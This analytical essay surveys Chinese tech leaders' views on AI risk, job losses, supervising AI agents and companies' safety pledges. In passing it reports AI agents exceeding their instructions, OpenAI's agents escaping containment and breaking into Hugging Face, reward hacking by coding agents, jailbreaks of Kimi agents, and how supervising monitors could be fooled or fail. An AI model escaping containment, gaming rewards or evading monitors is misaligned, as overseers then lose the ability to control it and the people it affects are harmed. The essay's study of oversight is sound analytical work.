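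His earlier warnings had been more practical. In 2019 he spoke at the World Intelligence Congress in Tianjin. 21CTO's *Why AI Needs Human Ethics*, a second-hand summary, records him asking who should take over an unmanned system when its sensors fail or an attacker compromises them. He said that training data had caused flaws in facial recognition. He also wanted security firms to attack AI systems before launch, so that experts would find the weaknesses before customers did. His only broader warning was that AI without humanistic thinking could end in tragedy.

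ChatGPT made Zhou both more alarmed about AI and more eager to build it. On March 29, 2023, Elon Musk and a group of AI experts called for a six-month pause in developing systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Zhou dismissed their concerns the next day, writing on the social media platform Weibo that not developing such models would be the biggest risk, according to Liu's *360 Security Group founders says it's too early to worry about risks* (2023). He also said that any risks from GPT-5 would not affect work on China's own models, according to Global Times' *AI development ‘should not stop’, as new industrial revolution could emerge* (2023).

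But in his Weibo post about the letter, Zhou predicted that somewhere between GPT-6 and GPT-8 the models would "develop consciousness, and even evolve into a new species", according to the South China Morning Post. China Banking News reported that he also predicted language models might one day update and upgrade themselves and evolve exponentially, which is close to the last of his four facts.

Someone can consistently believe that a new species is coming and that China shouldn't stop building it. Other countries might build it anyway, or China might need its own AI to defend against it. Zhou's later remedy fits the second reason. Neither reason fully answers the letter, which asked every laboratory to pause.

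He was more cautious about using the models than about building them. Later in 2023 he told a conference in Beijing that government bodies and companies should at first treat language models as a "co-pilot", Shen reported in *Large language models should be ‘kept in a cage’ during initial adoption*. His support for building AI while using it cautiously has been much steadier than his views on machine consciousness. In 2019 he wanted tests before launch, in 2023 he wanted models kept "in a cage" but no pause in development, and in 2026 he wants supervision without a halt.

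In 2024 Zhou mostly discussed ordinary security. Before that year's Two Sessions he told China Daily that he would propose state regulation of AI security, and spoke of significant dangers in the technology, its content and its ethics, including more convincing deepfakes. In July he said the two main challenges were weaknesses in the models and criminals who use AI to write attack software and build phishing websites. Ma (2024), in *360 Group invest in cybersecurity large models*, also reported that he thought only AI could counter such threats.

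A year later, at the 2025 Two Sessions, he defended hallucination as an inherent trait of AI. He said a model without it wouldn't be intelligent, because the same ability to make unexpected connections could help to imagine new drug molecules. He thought regulators should tolerate minor errors and give companies time to correct them. In the same interview, Global Times' *‘Using AI to secure AI’ in large language model applications* (2025), he discussed agents mainly as targets for hackers, who he feared would make them send harmful emails or halt production lines.

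By March 2026 he was warning that OpenClaw could hallucinate and wipe a user's C drive. He had earlier praised hallucination for its creativity, but it had become a hazard once the system could act. 中評社 reported that he still said the risks weren't hard to resolve. His three suggestions were to bring agents into real business settings, to build a public platform that makes them easier to use, and to reform the software industry and train people. All three would spread agents more widely without limiting what an agent may do.

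The July incident seems to have changed his emphasis. He called it a watershed, and in September the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, carried a video of him discussing it. On August 17 he commented on reports that Musk was feeding the data and processes of his rocket company SpaceX into an AI system. *周鸿祎评马斯克把SpaceX装进AI* (前沿科技新动向, 2026), another article written by AI, reports him as saying that the danger grows as agents become more capable, and that the risk from agents is ten times as serious as the risk from models. He also argued that the filters used to control what a model says can't stop an agent from taking harmful actions.

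The article gives no basis for "ten times", which could refer to the number of incidents, the cost of each or the number of people affected. It is best read as "much worse". In 2025 Zhou mainly feared that hackers would attack agents, but by August 2026 he feared that agents would cause harm while carrying out their owners' instructions.

### Using AI to supervise AI

Zhou's remedy is *yi mo zhi mo* (以模治模), roughly "using models to govern models". The argument is that an agent may find an opening and act on it before anyone notices, too fast for an organisation that sends each decision through several layers of approval. As 数码选购课 describes the scheme, a second model reads the agent's activity logs and written reasoning, tries to predict when it is about to overstep, and leaves the final judgement to a person. TMTPost's introduction describes a squad of "guards" for a company's thousands of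 agents, which would let staff observe and halt the agents and shut down their sandboxes, the isolated environments in which they run.

Much of the rest is conventional computer security. Zhou wants clear limits on what each agent may access, human approval for critical operations, and records for tracing every important action. 360's guide to OpenClaw, published in March 2026, has the motto "control first, then efficiency". According to 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】360集團發布OpenClaw安全部署指南，提出「先可控、再提效」原則* (2026), the guide advises individuals and small teams to isolate the agent, give it only the permissions it needs, and avoid running it with high privileges directly on their own machines. It advises companies and government bodies to route all of an agent's traffic through a gateway, and to separate the people who administer the system from those who audit it, build its tools or use it. The agent's logs go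 to a monitoring system that learns normal behaviour and raises an alarm at departures from it.

After the July incident he put forward six measures, which 前沿科技新动向 lists:

- isolate agents according to their permissions and the sensitivity of the data
- audit everything they do in real time
- search for software flaws before attackers find them
- share warnings between systems
- hold regular drills in which one team attacks and another defends
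- get AI companies and security companies to work together

Zhou compares this to nuclear power and aviation, where engineers assume that something will fail and install breakers and barriers in advance. If errors are certain, as he believes, containing them is more realistic than preventing every one. A contained failure may also be tolerable, which helps explain how he can call loss of control inevitable without calling for a halt.

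But regulators also license a nuclear reactor before it runs, and they can ground a whole type of aircraft after a crash. If AI should copy nuclear power and aviation, it should sometimes stop until someone has found the fault, which is close to what the pause letter asked for in 2023.

### Whether the supervisor would fail too

The supervisor is also an AI, so everything Zhou says about agents should apply to it. An attacker might manipulate it, or it might hallucinate. It might also pursue its goal by means its owners would reject, a tendency Zhou says all of today's models have. For example, if its developers reward it for raising few false alarms, it may learn to overlook awkward cases.

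His remarks offer a partial reply. 前沿科技新动向 describes the supervisor as a separate AI, independent of the one it watches, and in 数码选购课's account people keep the final say. The supervisor's independence matters a great deal, and a separate copy of the same model would not provide it. At an error rate of one in a thousand, Baidu's agents would botch a thousand tasks a week. If the supervisor misses one percent of those errors, ten get through. If it misses half because similar training leads it to make the same errors as the agent, 500 get through.

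Zhou could add that a supervisor has an easier job than the agent. It only has to recognise trouble and raise an alarm, not run a production line or write code, so its developers can give it very few powers. If it fails, it mostly stays silent, which is an advantage over the agent but also makes the failure hard to notice. The supervisor also depends partly on the agent's written reasoning, and Lianhe Zaobao points out that the steps a model displays may not fully reflect its internal calculations.

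This objection doesn't apply to the parts of the remedy that involve no AI. A rule that an agent can't delete a folder has no goal and can't hallucinate. But software enforces such rules, and Zhou's second fact is that AI finds flaws in software better than people do. OpenAI's agents got out of an environment that was supposed to contain them. At the September forum, He Ruimin, the Singapore government's chief AI officer, drew the usual lesson that people need several layers of defence, comparing them to slices of Swiss cheese because each has holes. This works as long as the holes don't line up, and similar models would have holes in similar places.

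Zhou's complaint that people are too slow applies to the last layer, human approval, but slowness need not make it unworkable. If one percent of a million weekly tasks needed approval and each took five minutes, about twenty full-time staff could do the work. Fixed rules could select those tasks without using a model, by sending every deletion or payment to a person. The staff would also have to understand what the agent was about to do, as Lianhe Zaobao notes, or they would approve whatever they were shown. Zhou expects self-improving AI to surpass human understanding. If he is right, the staff will find it harder each year to tell which requests to refuse, and they will have to rely more and more on the supervising model's advice.

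## Kai-Fu Lee, Jack Ma and others on harm to workers and society

Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI also wants people to oversee AI agents, but mainly because someone has to answer for what the agents do. He talks most about the danger that agents will take people's jobs. Chen Deli, a researcher at DeepSeek, fears that these job losses could unsettle society. Jack Ma, Alibaba's co-founder, worried in 2017 about people's work and pride, but in 2019 he told Elon Musk that AI was no threat to humanity. The weakest part of all three men's case is their assumption, for the most part, that people will stay in charge of the machines.

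### Lee's job forecasts

In *AI Superpowers* (2018), Lee predicted that AI would hit office workers as well as manual workers. According to the bookseller Bookstop's summary, he doubted that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, was the answer. He also urged the United States and China to accept the responsibilities that come with technological power.

In 2019, Kai-Fu Lee forecast that AI could displace about 40 percent of the world's jobs within 15 years. On December 2, 2026, in a recorded interview for a Fortune conference in Macau, he called that "a very conservative estimate" because language models and agents had improved faster than he expected. Ganglani (2026), in *Kai-Fu Lee now thinks AI will take far more than 40%*, reports that he thinks analysis, brainstorming and strategy are most at risk, along with much of the work of carrying out plans.

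In that account Lee gave no new figure or date, so his revised forecast is hard to check. The headline of Cointelegraph's *Former Google China boss doubles down* attributes to him the much bolder forecast that AI would take 50 percent of jobs by 2027. By December 2026 far fewer than half of all jobs had gone, and the forecast had at most a year left.

Ganglani compares Lee's view with a September 2026 report by the McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm. McKinsey expects the American economy to lose roughly 36 million jobs by 2035 and create about 41 million. About 160 million people work in the United States, so the losses come to a little over a fifth of today's jobs, or about half of Lee's original percentage. McKinsey thinks only about one displaced worker in seven will have a smooth path into a new job.

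Lee bases his forecast on how fast AI is advancing, but jobs disappear only when companies use it. He told the same conference that most chief executives treat AI like any other software, telling the head of IT to install it, setting aside a budget and doing nothing more. Robin Li has a similar complaint. If they are right, jobs will disappear more slowly than the technology allows, and someone could accept everything Lee says about agents and still think 2034 is too early. But the delay might end suddenly if a few companies reorganised around AI and undercut the rest.

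Lee's warnings about jobs have grown more alarming as some Western executives have softened theirs. In June, Mousicos (2026) reported in *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative* that Microsoft's AI chief was the latest to walk back comments about automating white-collar work. Lee sells AI systems to companies, so his prediction is also a claim about how much products like his can do.

He proposes taxing the wealth that AI creates and giving the money to workers who lose their jobs. He thinks this could work in most countries, but not in poor ones, which probably won't have any AI tycoons to tax. The proposal fits his earlier doubts about a basic income, since the money would go only to displaced workers. But officials would have to decide who counts as displaced. The term clearly covers an accountant whose firm replaces her with an AI agent, while it is less clear whether it covers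 a graduate whom no firm ever hires, or a shopkeeper who goes bankrupt because a competitor used AI better.

### His advice to workers

On August 7, 2026, Lee launched a new book at Peking University, *AI未来已来* ("The AI Future Is Here"). A reporter asked him what people could still do once AI was far cleverer than they were, and he replied that many paths remained open, according to The Paper's *李开复：AI时代，人的优势在“右脑”* (2026). Beijing Daily's *When AI Is Smarter Than Humans, What Can Humans Still Do?* (2026) lists his four suggestions for the general public:

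- move into fields with little or no data, because people can't beat AI where data is plentiful
- prefer open-ended work, such as plumbing, to closed work, such as an assembly line
- consider physical work, because robots lag behind AI models
- above all, choose work that depends on human relationships, such as nursing, teaching or selling to large clients

Robot makers' comments lend some support to his view of physical work. At the 2025 World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, Wang Xingxing of Unitree said that his industry still had a long way to go, partly because robots with different bodies produce inconsistent data. Zhu Qiuguo, who heads another robot company, said it was an open question whether robotic hands could manage long, uncertain tasks. "The only dignity left to humankind, perhaps, lies in our two hands," he added, according to Geopolitechs' *China's "Hangzhou Six Young Dragons"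 Share the Stage* (2025).

But Lee said only that open-ended manual work would be harder to replace for the next five to ten years. A 20-year-old who trained as a plumber on his advice would be at most 30 when that period ended. The advice would also work less well if millions of office workers retrained as plumbers, because plumbers' wages would fall and many of their customers would have less money to spend on repairs.

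Lee called the suggestion about relationships the most important. He said people will entrust their future, their safety or their children only to another person. Passengers in Baidu's driverless taxis, however, already entrust their safety to a machine. He may be right about children, and many patients will probably want a human nurse even if a robot can do the job. But people's preferences can change when the machine is cheaper or safer, and Lee gave no reason why they wouldn't.

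He separately advised exceptionally talented young people to develop the "right brain", his loose term for empathy, taste and vision, and said that AI has only a "left brain". He said no AI model could have invented the iPhone, reusable rockets or ChatGPT, because no data suggested they were worth trying. Hardly any people could have invented them either, so the examples don't help an ordinary worker much. Four months later, in Macau, he put brainstorming and strategy among the "left brain" work most at risk, and if AI does both, it is unclear how much of the vision he recommended is left for people to provide.

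### Whether he says different things in Chinese and English

Lee estimated how many jobs would disappear and proposed a tax when he spoke to an international business audience in Macau. Neither appears in the Chinese and English reports of the Beijing launch. In February 2026 he appeared on a Spring Festival programme made by the mobile service of China's state broadcaster. The discussion covered trends in AI and the skills young people need, according to the Global AI Innovation Governance Center's *Jiang Changjian in Conversation with Kai-Fu Lee* (2026), which republished the dialogue from Lee's WeChat account.

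This could mean he is franker in English, but the evidence is weak. In Beijing a journalist had asked what people could do, which invites career advice. Reporters also choose which remarks to include. The Paper reported that he considered manual work safe for only five to ten years, while Beijing Daily wrote only that such jobs "still offer abundant opportunities".

His main ideas were the same in Beijing and Macau. In Beijing he told people to become responsible individuals whom others could hold accountable and trust to manage AI, and in Macau he said that companies would need such people. He can be just as upbeat in English. Penguin's *AI Native* presents his 2026 English book as a guide for leaders to "the defining management challenge of our time". His American publisher, Penguin Random House, says that the best agents can now do in minutes, for much less money, what the cleverest office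 workers do in a day. A worker might read that as a threat, but the blurb presents it to employers as an opportunity. His emphasis seems to depend more on whether he is addressing workers or their bosses than on the language he uses.

### Weapons, fakes and very clever employees

Lee has written about dangers other than unemployment. In 2021 he and the novelist Chen Qiufan published *AI 2041*, which its publisher, Penguin Random House, describes as ten short stories with commentary. A blog post of the same name, *AI 2041* (2026), summarises the book's warnings that quantum computers might break the encryption protecting the financial system and that deepfakes might become undetectable. The book also discusses the ethical and existential risks of weapons that operate without human control.

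The first two dangers involve misuse, since somebody has to break the encryption or make the fake. Autonomous weapons are harder to classify, because a general who sends them to attack a city is misusing them, but if they attack the wrong target and nobody can recall them in time, that is loss of control. So at least one danger in Lee's work can arise without anyone having bad intentions.

Lee's recent remarks also suggest that he thinks AI is very capable. In Beijing he said that it would have the advantage in every field that involves data. In Macau he told companies that they "could add 10,000 AI workers, each with IQ 300". No person has an IQ of 300, so the number isn't literal, but if it means anything, it means superintelligence. Many safety researchers would ask whether anyone could control such a system. In Ganglani's account, Lee talks about how much more a company could do with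 these workers and who would be responsible for them.

### Jack Ma's answer to Elon Musk

Jack Ma was much less impressed by machines. He debated Elon Musk on August 29, 2019, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, though the two mostly delivered alternating monologues, according to Pandaily's *Elon Musk and Jack Ma Debate AI at World AI Conference*. Musk said people underestimate AI because they imagine something like a smart human, when it will be "much smarter than the smartest human you will ever know", according to Cook (2019) in *BATTLE OF THE BILLIONAIRES*. Ma thought AI posed no threat to humanity. Musk replied that these were "famous last words", according to an AFP report carried by BSS (2019).

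CGTN (2019) reported Ma's reason. He said that computers can never surpass human intelligence because humans created them. He had seen people make computers, he said, but never the reverse. His argument has roughly this form:

1. Humans created computers.
2. Nothing can become more intelligent than its creator.

Conclusion: computers can't become more intelligent than humans.

The argument depends on its second premise, and there are good reasons to doubt it. People build machines to do things that they can't do themselves. AlphaGo played Go better than any of its programmers, and Ma had called its success "a humiliation of humans" two years earlier. He could reply that Go is a narrow skill and he meant something wider, perhaps wisdom. But then he would need to explain why people can build machines that surpass them at one mental task after another but can never build machines that surpass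 them at most mental tasks.

Ma's argument would be better if it were about control. The maker of an ordinary machine decides what each part does, so they usually understand it and can fix it. This is much less true of modern AI, because developers train a language model on data and rewards rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They often find out what it can do only by testing it. Even if Ma were right about intelligence, people wouldn't be safe, because an AI agent can do damage without being cleverer than its owner.

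They also disagreed about work. Ma expected AI to give people a 12-hour working week, while Musk thought it would make jobs "kind of pointless" and that the last job would be writing AI software. Wccftech pointed out that Ma had championed the Chinese technology industry's "996" routine, from 9am to 9pm, six days a week, which is six times as long as the week he forecast. It also asked whether people would still earn the same. Ma barely addressed this, though a 12-hour week could leave people poor if their pay fell with their hours. Lee's tax is meant to deal with the same problem.

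In 2025 Ma said that AI should serve people, not lord over them. This is compatible with his argument in Shanghai that machines can never surpass their makers, but that argument makes it a stranger request.

### Chen Deli at Wuzhen

On November 7, 2025, DeepSeek made a rare public appearance at the World Internet Conference, on a panel of six technology companies from Hangzhou. The other five sent founders or chief executives, but DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, sent Chen Deli, a senior researcher. The headline of Gizmodo's *I view the impact it could have on society negatively* wrongly counted him among DeepSeek's leadership. According to CafeF's *Bí ẩn DeepSeek*, he was still a senior researcher in April 2026 but had become one of the company's few public faces. Tech Buzz China's *CHEN Deli (陈德立)* (2026) lists alignment, the work of making AI do what people intend, among his research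 subjects.

Chen divided the future into three periods and gave technology companies a role in each, according to Geopolitechs. For three to five years, people and AI will enjoy a "honeymoon", and companies should be evangelists who make the technology widely available. Five to ten years from now, AI will begin to replace some jobs, and companies should be whistle-blowers who tell the public which jobs are at risk and which skills are losing value. After ten to twenty years, AI may replace human labour so widely that it destabilises the social order, and companies should then be guardians who keep people safe and help rebuild society.

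News reports differ on how much work the DeepSeek researcher thinks AI will take over. The English version from Reuters in RTHK's *DeepSeek rep warns of huge job losses as AI improves* (2025) differs from the one in TMTPost's *DeepSeek Researcher Warns of AI's Long-Term Risks at World Internet Conference*, and neither matches the Chinese wording that Tech Buzz China takes from the technology site QbitAI.

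| Source | When | How much work AI could take over |
|---|---|---|
| RTHK (Reuters) | in 10–20 years | "the rest of work" |
| TMTPost | in 10–20 years | "most human work" |
| Tech Buzz China (from QbitAI) | after ten years | 绝大多数工作, "the vast majority of jobs" |

The Chinese sentence, which also includes *yexu* (也许), "perhaps", is probably the closest to what he said. "The rest" suggests that no work at all would remain, which is probably too strong. His best-known line is also stronger in English. In the Reuters version, he is "extremely positive about the technology" but views its possible effect on society "negatively". In QbitAI's Chinese, he says that AI may have a negative effect on society in the long term. He is worried in both versions, but more tentative in the Chinese.

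Chen worries mainly because AI differs from earlier inventions. Until now, he said, people had the intelligence and applied it to tools. AI could become intelligent in its own right and might surpass people. As a result, it may not create enough new jobs to replace the ones it takes. When looms replaced weavers, the weavers or their children could move to work that looms couldn't do. If AI can learn new jobs as quickly as people can, displaced workers may have no other work to move to.

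This is the main disagreement between Chen and Robin Li, who expects jobs to converge on building and selling. Economists might add that people can find work even if AI does everything better, as long as the supply of AI is limited. But that work wouldn't necessarily pay a decent wage. If running an agent costs a dollar an hour, an employer has little reason to pay a person much more for the same work.

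Chen's remedy would require companies to act against their own interests. As whistle-blowers, they would be warning people about their own products, whereas whistle-blowers usually expose somebody else's wrongdoing. That may be easy enough while the warning also advertises the products, but acting as guardians could cost them a lot of money. Chen said that slowing AI down is unlikely because "everyone is trying to profit from it", according to DIGITIMES's *As AI advances, DeepSeek calls for moral accountability*. If profit prevents companies from slowing down now, it could also prevent them from protecting people later, when they would have more to lose.

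At the next Wuzhen conference, in November 2026, DeepSeek's representative Gao Xi said that the company's real competitor was time and that developers should race to bring about AGI, according to 聯合新聞網's *AI開源助攻AGI發展？* (2026). This fits the evangelist's role that Chen assigned to these years, but racing would also bring the later periods closer.

### Whether people would stay in charge

Lee argues that people must be in charge because AI "can't take accountability", which he calls "a fatal flaw". He says punishing it would be pointless, since all anyone could do is unplug the machine or remove the software. He therefore argues that for every consequential task, a person must direct the AI workers and answer to management, the board and shareholders.

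That is a good reason to make someone responsible, but it doesn't show that this person could control the agents. A manager overseeing Lee's 10,000 AI workers for eight hours would have less than three seconds for each. The company could hire more overseers, but like the human approvers in Zhou's scheme, they may not know when to say no to a system far cleverer than they are.

The flaw that Lee identifies also makes control harder. Boards keep clever employees honest partly by threatening to sack or sue them, and an AI system may not care about either. People would stop a dangerous system by unplugging it, even though that may be useless as a punishment. They lose control when they can't unplug it in time, as happened for a while in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Nobody had ordered that attack, and it involved no job losses or weapons.

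Chen comes closest to giving up the assumption that AI will do only the jobs companies give it. If AI becomes independent and more intelligent than people, it might do other things. He discussed what this would mean for employment and left it to technology companies to protect humanity, but they can protect people from AI only as long as they control it.

Lee and Chen still have good reasons to talk about jobs. AI agents already do work that companies used to pay people for, and they could make many people poorer even if they always followed instructions. A government that prepared only for AI that disobeys would have no help to offer those people. Society could also lose control even if every AI system did what its operator asked. If each company let AI make its decisions because that was faster and cheaper, after a few years no company could take those decisions back without losing to its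 competitors. Workers would have less power to object, because a strike doesn't hurt an employer who no longer needs them. Lee's tax would then be hard to keep in place, because the people paying it would have most of the power.

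## What the makers of the largest Chinese models say and have signed

Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, looks forward to machines doing nearly all of the world's thinking. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, has signed a call to ban superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that companies can build it safely. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek hardly speaks in public. All three companies have signed pledges about AI safety. Some of these pledges are easier to check than opinions because they commit the company to publishing something.

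### Eddie Wu on machine thinking

Alibaba's stated goal is superintelligence. In September 2025, Wu described three stages towards it, in which AI first learns from people, then acts to assist them, and finally improves itself and surpasses them. Wu presented this last stage, recursive self-improvement, as progress towards the goal, while Zhou Hongyi of 360 counts it among his reasons to fear AI's power.

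A year later, on September 22, 2026, Wu gave the opening speech at Alibaba Cloud's Apsara Conference in Hangzhou. Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold* (2026) reports his claim that machine thinking could one day be 1,000 times greater than human thinking. His figures are about how much thinking machines will do, although the headline sounds like a forecast of how clever they will be. He said machines do less than 3 percent of all thinking today and will eventually do 99.9 percent of cognitive work, the same share they already do of physical work. If people do the other 0.1 percent, machines will think about 1,000 times as much. To get there from 3 percent, machine thinking would have to grow about 32,000-fold even if human thinking did not grow, which fits his remark that there is room for growth of tens of thousands of times.

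The 3 percent figure depends heavily on what counts as thinking. A laptop does more arithmetic in a second than a person could do in a lifetime, so Wu must have left out most ordinary computing. His general forecast matters more than the figures. He expects the best thinking to change from a luxury into a commodity, with millions of AI scientists and experts in every specialised field, and he thinks this could change society more than the Industrial Revolution did.

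Yicai Global's account of the speech mentions no dangers or safeguards. The reporter may have left out something Wu said about them, and Wu was also there to unveil a new AI chip. But his emphasis isn't unusual for Alibaba. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies from the United States, China and Europe, found that Alibaba's leaders rarely discuss extreme risks in public. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce those risks.

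The reported speech comes closest to reassurance in its closing line, "The more powerful AI becomes, the more powerful humans become." This is true as long as people direct the machines. But people who hand over 99.9 percent of the thinking may also hand over much of the directing, because thinking includes choosing what to build and noticing when the plan is bad. Wu's comparison with physical work obscures this risk, since a crane lifts far more than its operator can and nobody worries that it will choose what to build. At Wu's ratio, people who spent all their own thinking on checking the machines would have 3.6 seconds for each hour of machine thought.

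Wu could reply that the head of a large company already directs far more thinking than one person could check. But employees can take responsibility for their work, which Kai-Fu Lee points out AI can't do.

Alibaba's own researchers have written plainly about one reason to check: reward hacking, in which an AI system finds a way to score well without doing the task as intended. Colville, in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, quotes a June paper on coding agents by the company's Qwen team, which calls reward hacking "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective". Zhou, who sells protection against agents, makes much the same claim about them and their goals, but the Qwen team trains them. The paper doesn't show that Alibaba has lost control of anything, but the problem it describes would matter a great deal if such agents did almost all of the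 world's cognitive work.

### Zhang Peng's signatures

Zhang Peng, whose company Zhipu uses the name Z.ai abroad, has signed stronger warnings than Wu has. In March 2024 he signed a statement by Chinese and Western scientists who had met in Beijing. The statement warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes", Silicon UK reported. It also proposed red lines for AI, including that no system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance".

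Li Hang of ByteDance also signed the statement. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13*, a newsletter from a Chinese AI safety organisation, called the two signatures notable because neither man had previously expressed major concerns about the most advanced AI. It added that the statement did not commit their companies to anything concrete. The signatory list of the *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the meetings that produced the statement, describes Zhang as Zhipu's founder and chief executive, so he at least could have made it company policy.

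The red line on self-improvement forbids only improvement without human approval and assistance, so a company could pursue Wu's third stage without crossing the line if someone approved each new version. Like the human approvers in Zhou's scheme, that person may not understand what they are approving.

In October 2025 Zhang went further and signed the Superintelligence Statement, an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) lists signatures at eight AI companies. Six people at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI had signed, none of them in corporate leadership, and Zhang was the only chief executive it lists.

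Only weeks before, on September 30, he had played down superintelligence while launching a new model, GLM-4.6. He said superintelligence might arrive by 2030 but would probably surpass people only in some respects, according to Business Day's *China AI start-up downplays artificial superintelligence* (2025). He also thought the concept was too vague to put a date on.

These positions are compatible, since someone can be unsure when a danger will arrive and still want a rule in place beforehand. But the term "superintelligence" is vague, which makes its arrival hard to predict and would also make a ban hard to enforce, because an inspector would need to know which systems count as superintelligent. Zhang's forecast also makes his signature a smaller commitment, because if nothing that Zhipu builds before 2030 will surpass people in all areas, the ban may not affect the company's plans for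 years.

It is also not hypocritical to call for a ban and keep building in the meantime. A shopkeeper can want a law that closes every shop on Sundays and still open on Sundays while competitors do. But this argument excuses Zhipu only from steps that would put it at a disadvantage if it took them alone. It doesn't excuse Zhipu from publishing a safety policy, which it promised in 2024 to do and which several of its competitors have done.

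There is less evidence of what Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, thinks. The Future of Life Institute reports in its index that he and Zhang have both acknowledged a need to prepare for existential risks and to align superintelligent systems, but it does not quote Tang. Without his own words, it is unclear whether he thinks the danger is likely or what he would give up to avoid it.

### DeepSeek, Moonshot, ByteDance, Tencent and MiniMax

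Liang Wenfeng's silence is even harder to interpret. The Future of Life Institute cites a Reuters report that Beijing told DeepSeek not to talk to the media without approval. He may be worried about AI, unconcerned, or not free to discuss it.

His staff have said a little more. DeepSeek's head of AI governance spoke about ethical guardrails at an open-source conference in September 2025, two months before Chen Deli's warning at Wuzhen about jobs. The company has also published a general description of how it trains its models. In it, DeepSeek says that it tests them for safety, attacks them to find weaknesses and combines automatic filters with human review, according to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). The company admits that it can't guarantee its models will never give false information.

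DeepSeek's advice on agents is more specific. Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks* reports that the company recommends restricting what agents may access, isolating complex tasks and requiring a person to approve significant operations. 360's guide to OpenClaw gives much the same advice, so the two companies agree on how to contain an agent today, although Zhou talks constantly about loss of control and Liang doesn't talk about it at all.

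The Future of Life Institute doesn't grade Moonshot, MiniMax, ByteDance or Tencent, so its index contains no comparable record of what their leaders have said. That doesn't show that Yang Zhilin of Moonshot, Yan Junjie of MiniMax, or the heads of ByteDance and Tencent have nothing to say about AGI and safety. Pony Ma's list of what a company needs to succeed in AI dates from 2017, long before Tencent had a large language model to sell, so it can't be taken as his current opinion.

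Mint reported that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, began a review after outside researchers got Kimi agents to explain how to carry out assassinations and produce biological weapons. Both are forms of misuse. In October 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported curbs on the use of Kimi for computer attacks.

ByteDance created a top-level department for AI data and safety in August 2026, on the same level as Douyin, its Chinese version of TikTok. Nearly all of the department's reported work is finding and cleaning training data, generating synthetic data and checking quality, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026). Clean data can make a model safer, but ByteDance couldn't learn from any of these tasks whether an agent was about to exceed its instructions. Mint reports that Tencent has a safety framework for data,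 algorithms and operations, but doesn't say what would lead Tencent to hold back a model.

### What the companies promised

Chinese AI companies have signed several voluntary pledges since 2024. Three of them are closely related:

| Pledge | Date | Chinese signatories | Main promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | May 2024 | Zhipu | Publish a safety framework, set red lines for severe risks, and plan what to do if a model crosses them |
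| AI Safety Commitments of China's AI industry alliance | December 2024 | 17 companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent | Attack models to find severe threats, be open about what they can and can't do, protect data and infrastructure |
| Restatement at the World AI Conference, Shanghai | July 2025 | Fewer of the main companies; DeepSeek absent | Much the same, with a little more on international cooperation and frontier risks |

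Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, signed the first pledge at a summit in Seoul, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s Zhipu AI joins 15 tech firms including Google, Microsoft*. Each company is meant to decide in advance which abilities would make a model too dangerous, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, then test for them and follow its plan if it finds them. Publishing the framework lets outsiders see whether the company kept to its plan when it could have made money by ignoring it.

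Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit. Singer (2025) suggests in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the others may not have lacked interest, because the organisers approached several Chinese companies beforehand. Seven months later, 17 companies signed the industry alliance's version. Singer writes that 16 of them had not made such promises before, which implies that Zhipu signed both.

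Singer finds that the Seoul commitments probably inspired the Chinese ones, because the two texts are very similar and some of the wording is identical. The main difference is that red lines are central to the Seoul commitments but not to the Chinese ones. He suggests that they might have seemed too restrictive while the government was trying to encourage the use of AI. A company without a red line could test a model, find something alarming and release it anyway without clearly breaking its commitments.

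The Chinese pledge goes further than the Seoul commitments in other ways. Its signatories promise more protection of data and critical infrastructure, and it has a specific line on safety measures for open-source projects, which suits companies that let anyone download their models. Singer translates *anquan*, in the pledge's Chinese title, as "safety", but the promises about data and infrastructure are closer to "security".

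The alliance operates under the guidance of China's industry ministry. Singer writes that its earlier recommendations and a joint pledge from 2019 and 2020 became a basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A promise to the alliance may therefore later become a legal duty, which gives companies a reason to help write it.

The July 2025 restatement came under a new body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents China in talks with other countries' AI safety institutes. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* called DeepSeek's absence from the restatement conspicuous but did not explain it. No one has reported that DeepSeek withdrew its December 2024 signature.

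The companies that did sign again took on little extra scrutiny. AI Frontiers reported that the association had no staff or budget of its own. Some of its member institutions test models, but the association itself doesn't, according to *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025).

Thirteen Chinese companies have also signed the alliance's commitments on the safety of AI agents. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* notes that the alliance was working on agents before OpenClaw became popular. The industry was therefore already addressing, at least on paper, the worries that Zhou made famous in his videos.

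### What they have published

In 2025, AI Frontiers found that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. It used the plural "companies", so others had apparently joined Zhipu after the summit. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence until June 3, 2026, just over two years after the summit, and found that Zhipu still hadn't published a safety framework. Alibaba and DeepSeek hadn't either, though they had not signed at Seoul.

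The institute also organised the ban statement that Zhang signed, so it is not a neutral judge of AI companies. Its grades come from a panel of seven experts, who gave Zhipu and Alibaba a D- overall and DeepSeek an F. Other experts might have given higher grades. But anyone can check whether a framework exists, and Zhipu could refute the finding that it has none by linking to one.

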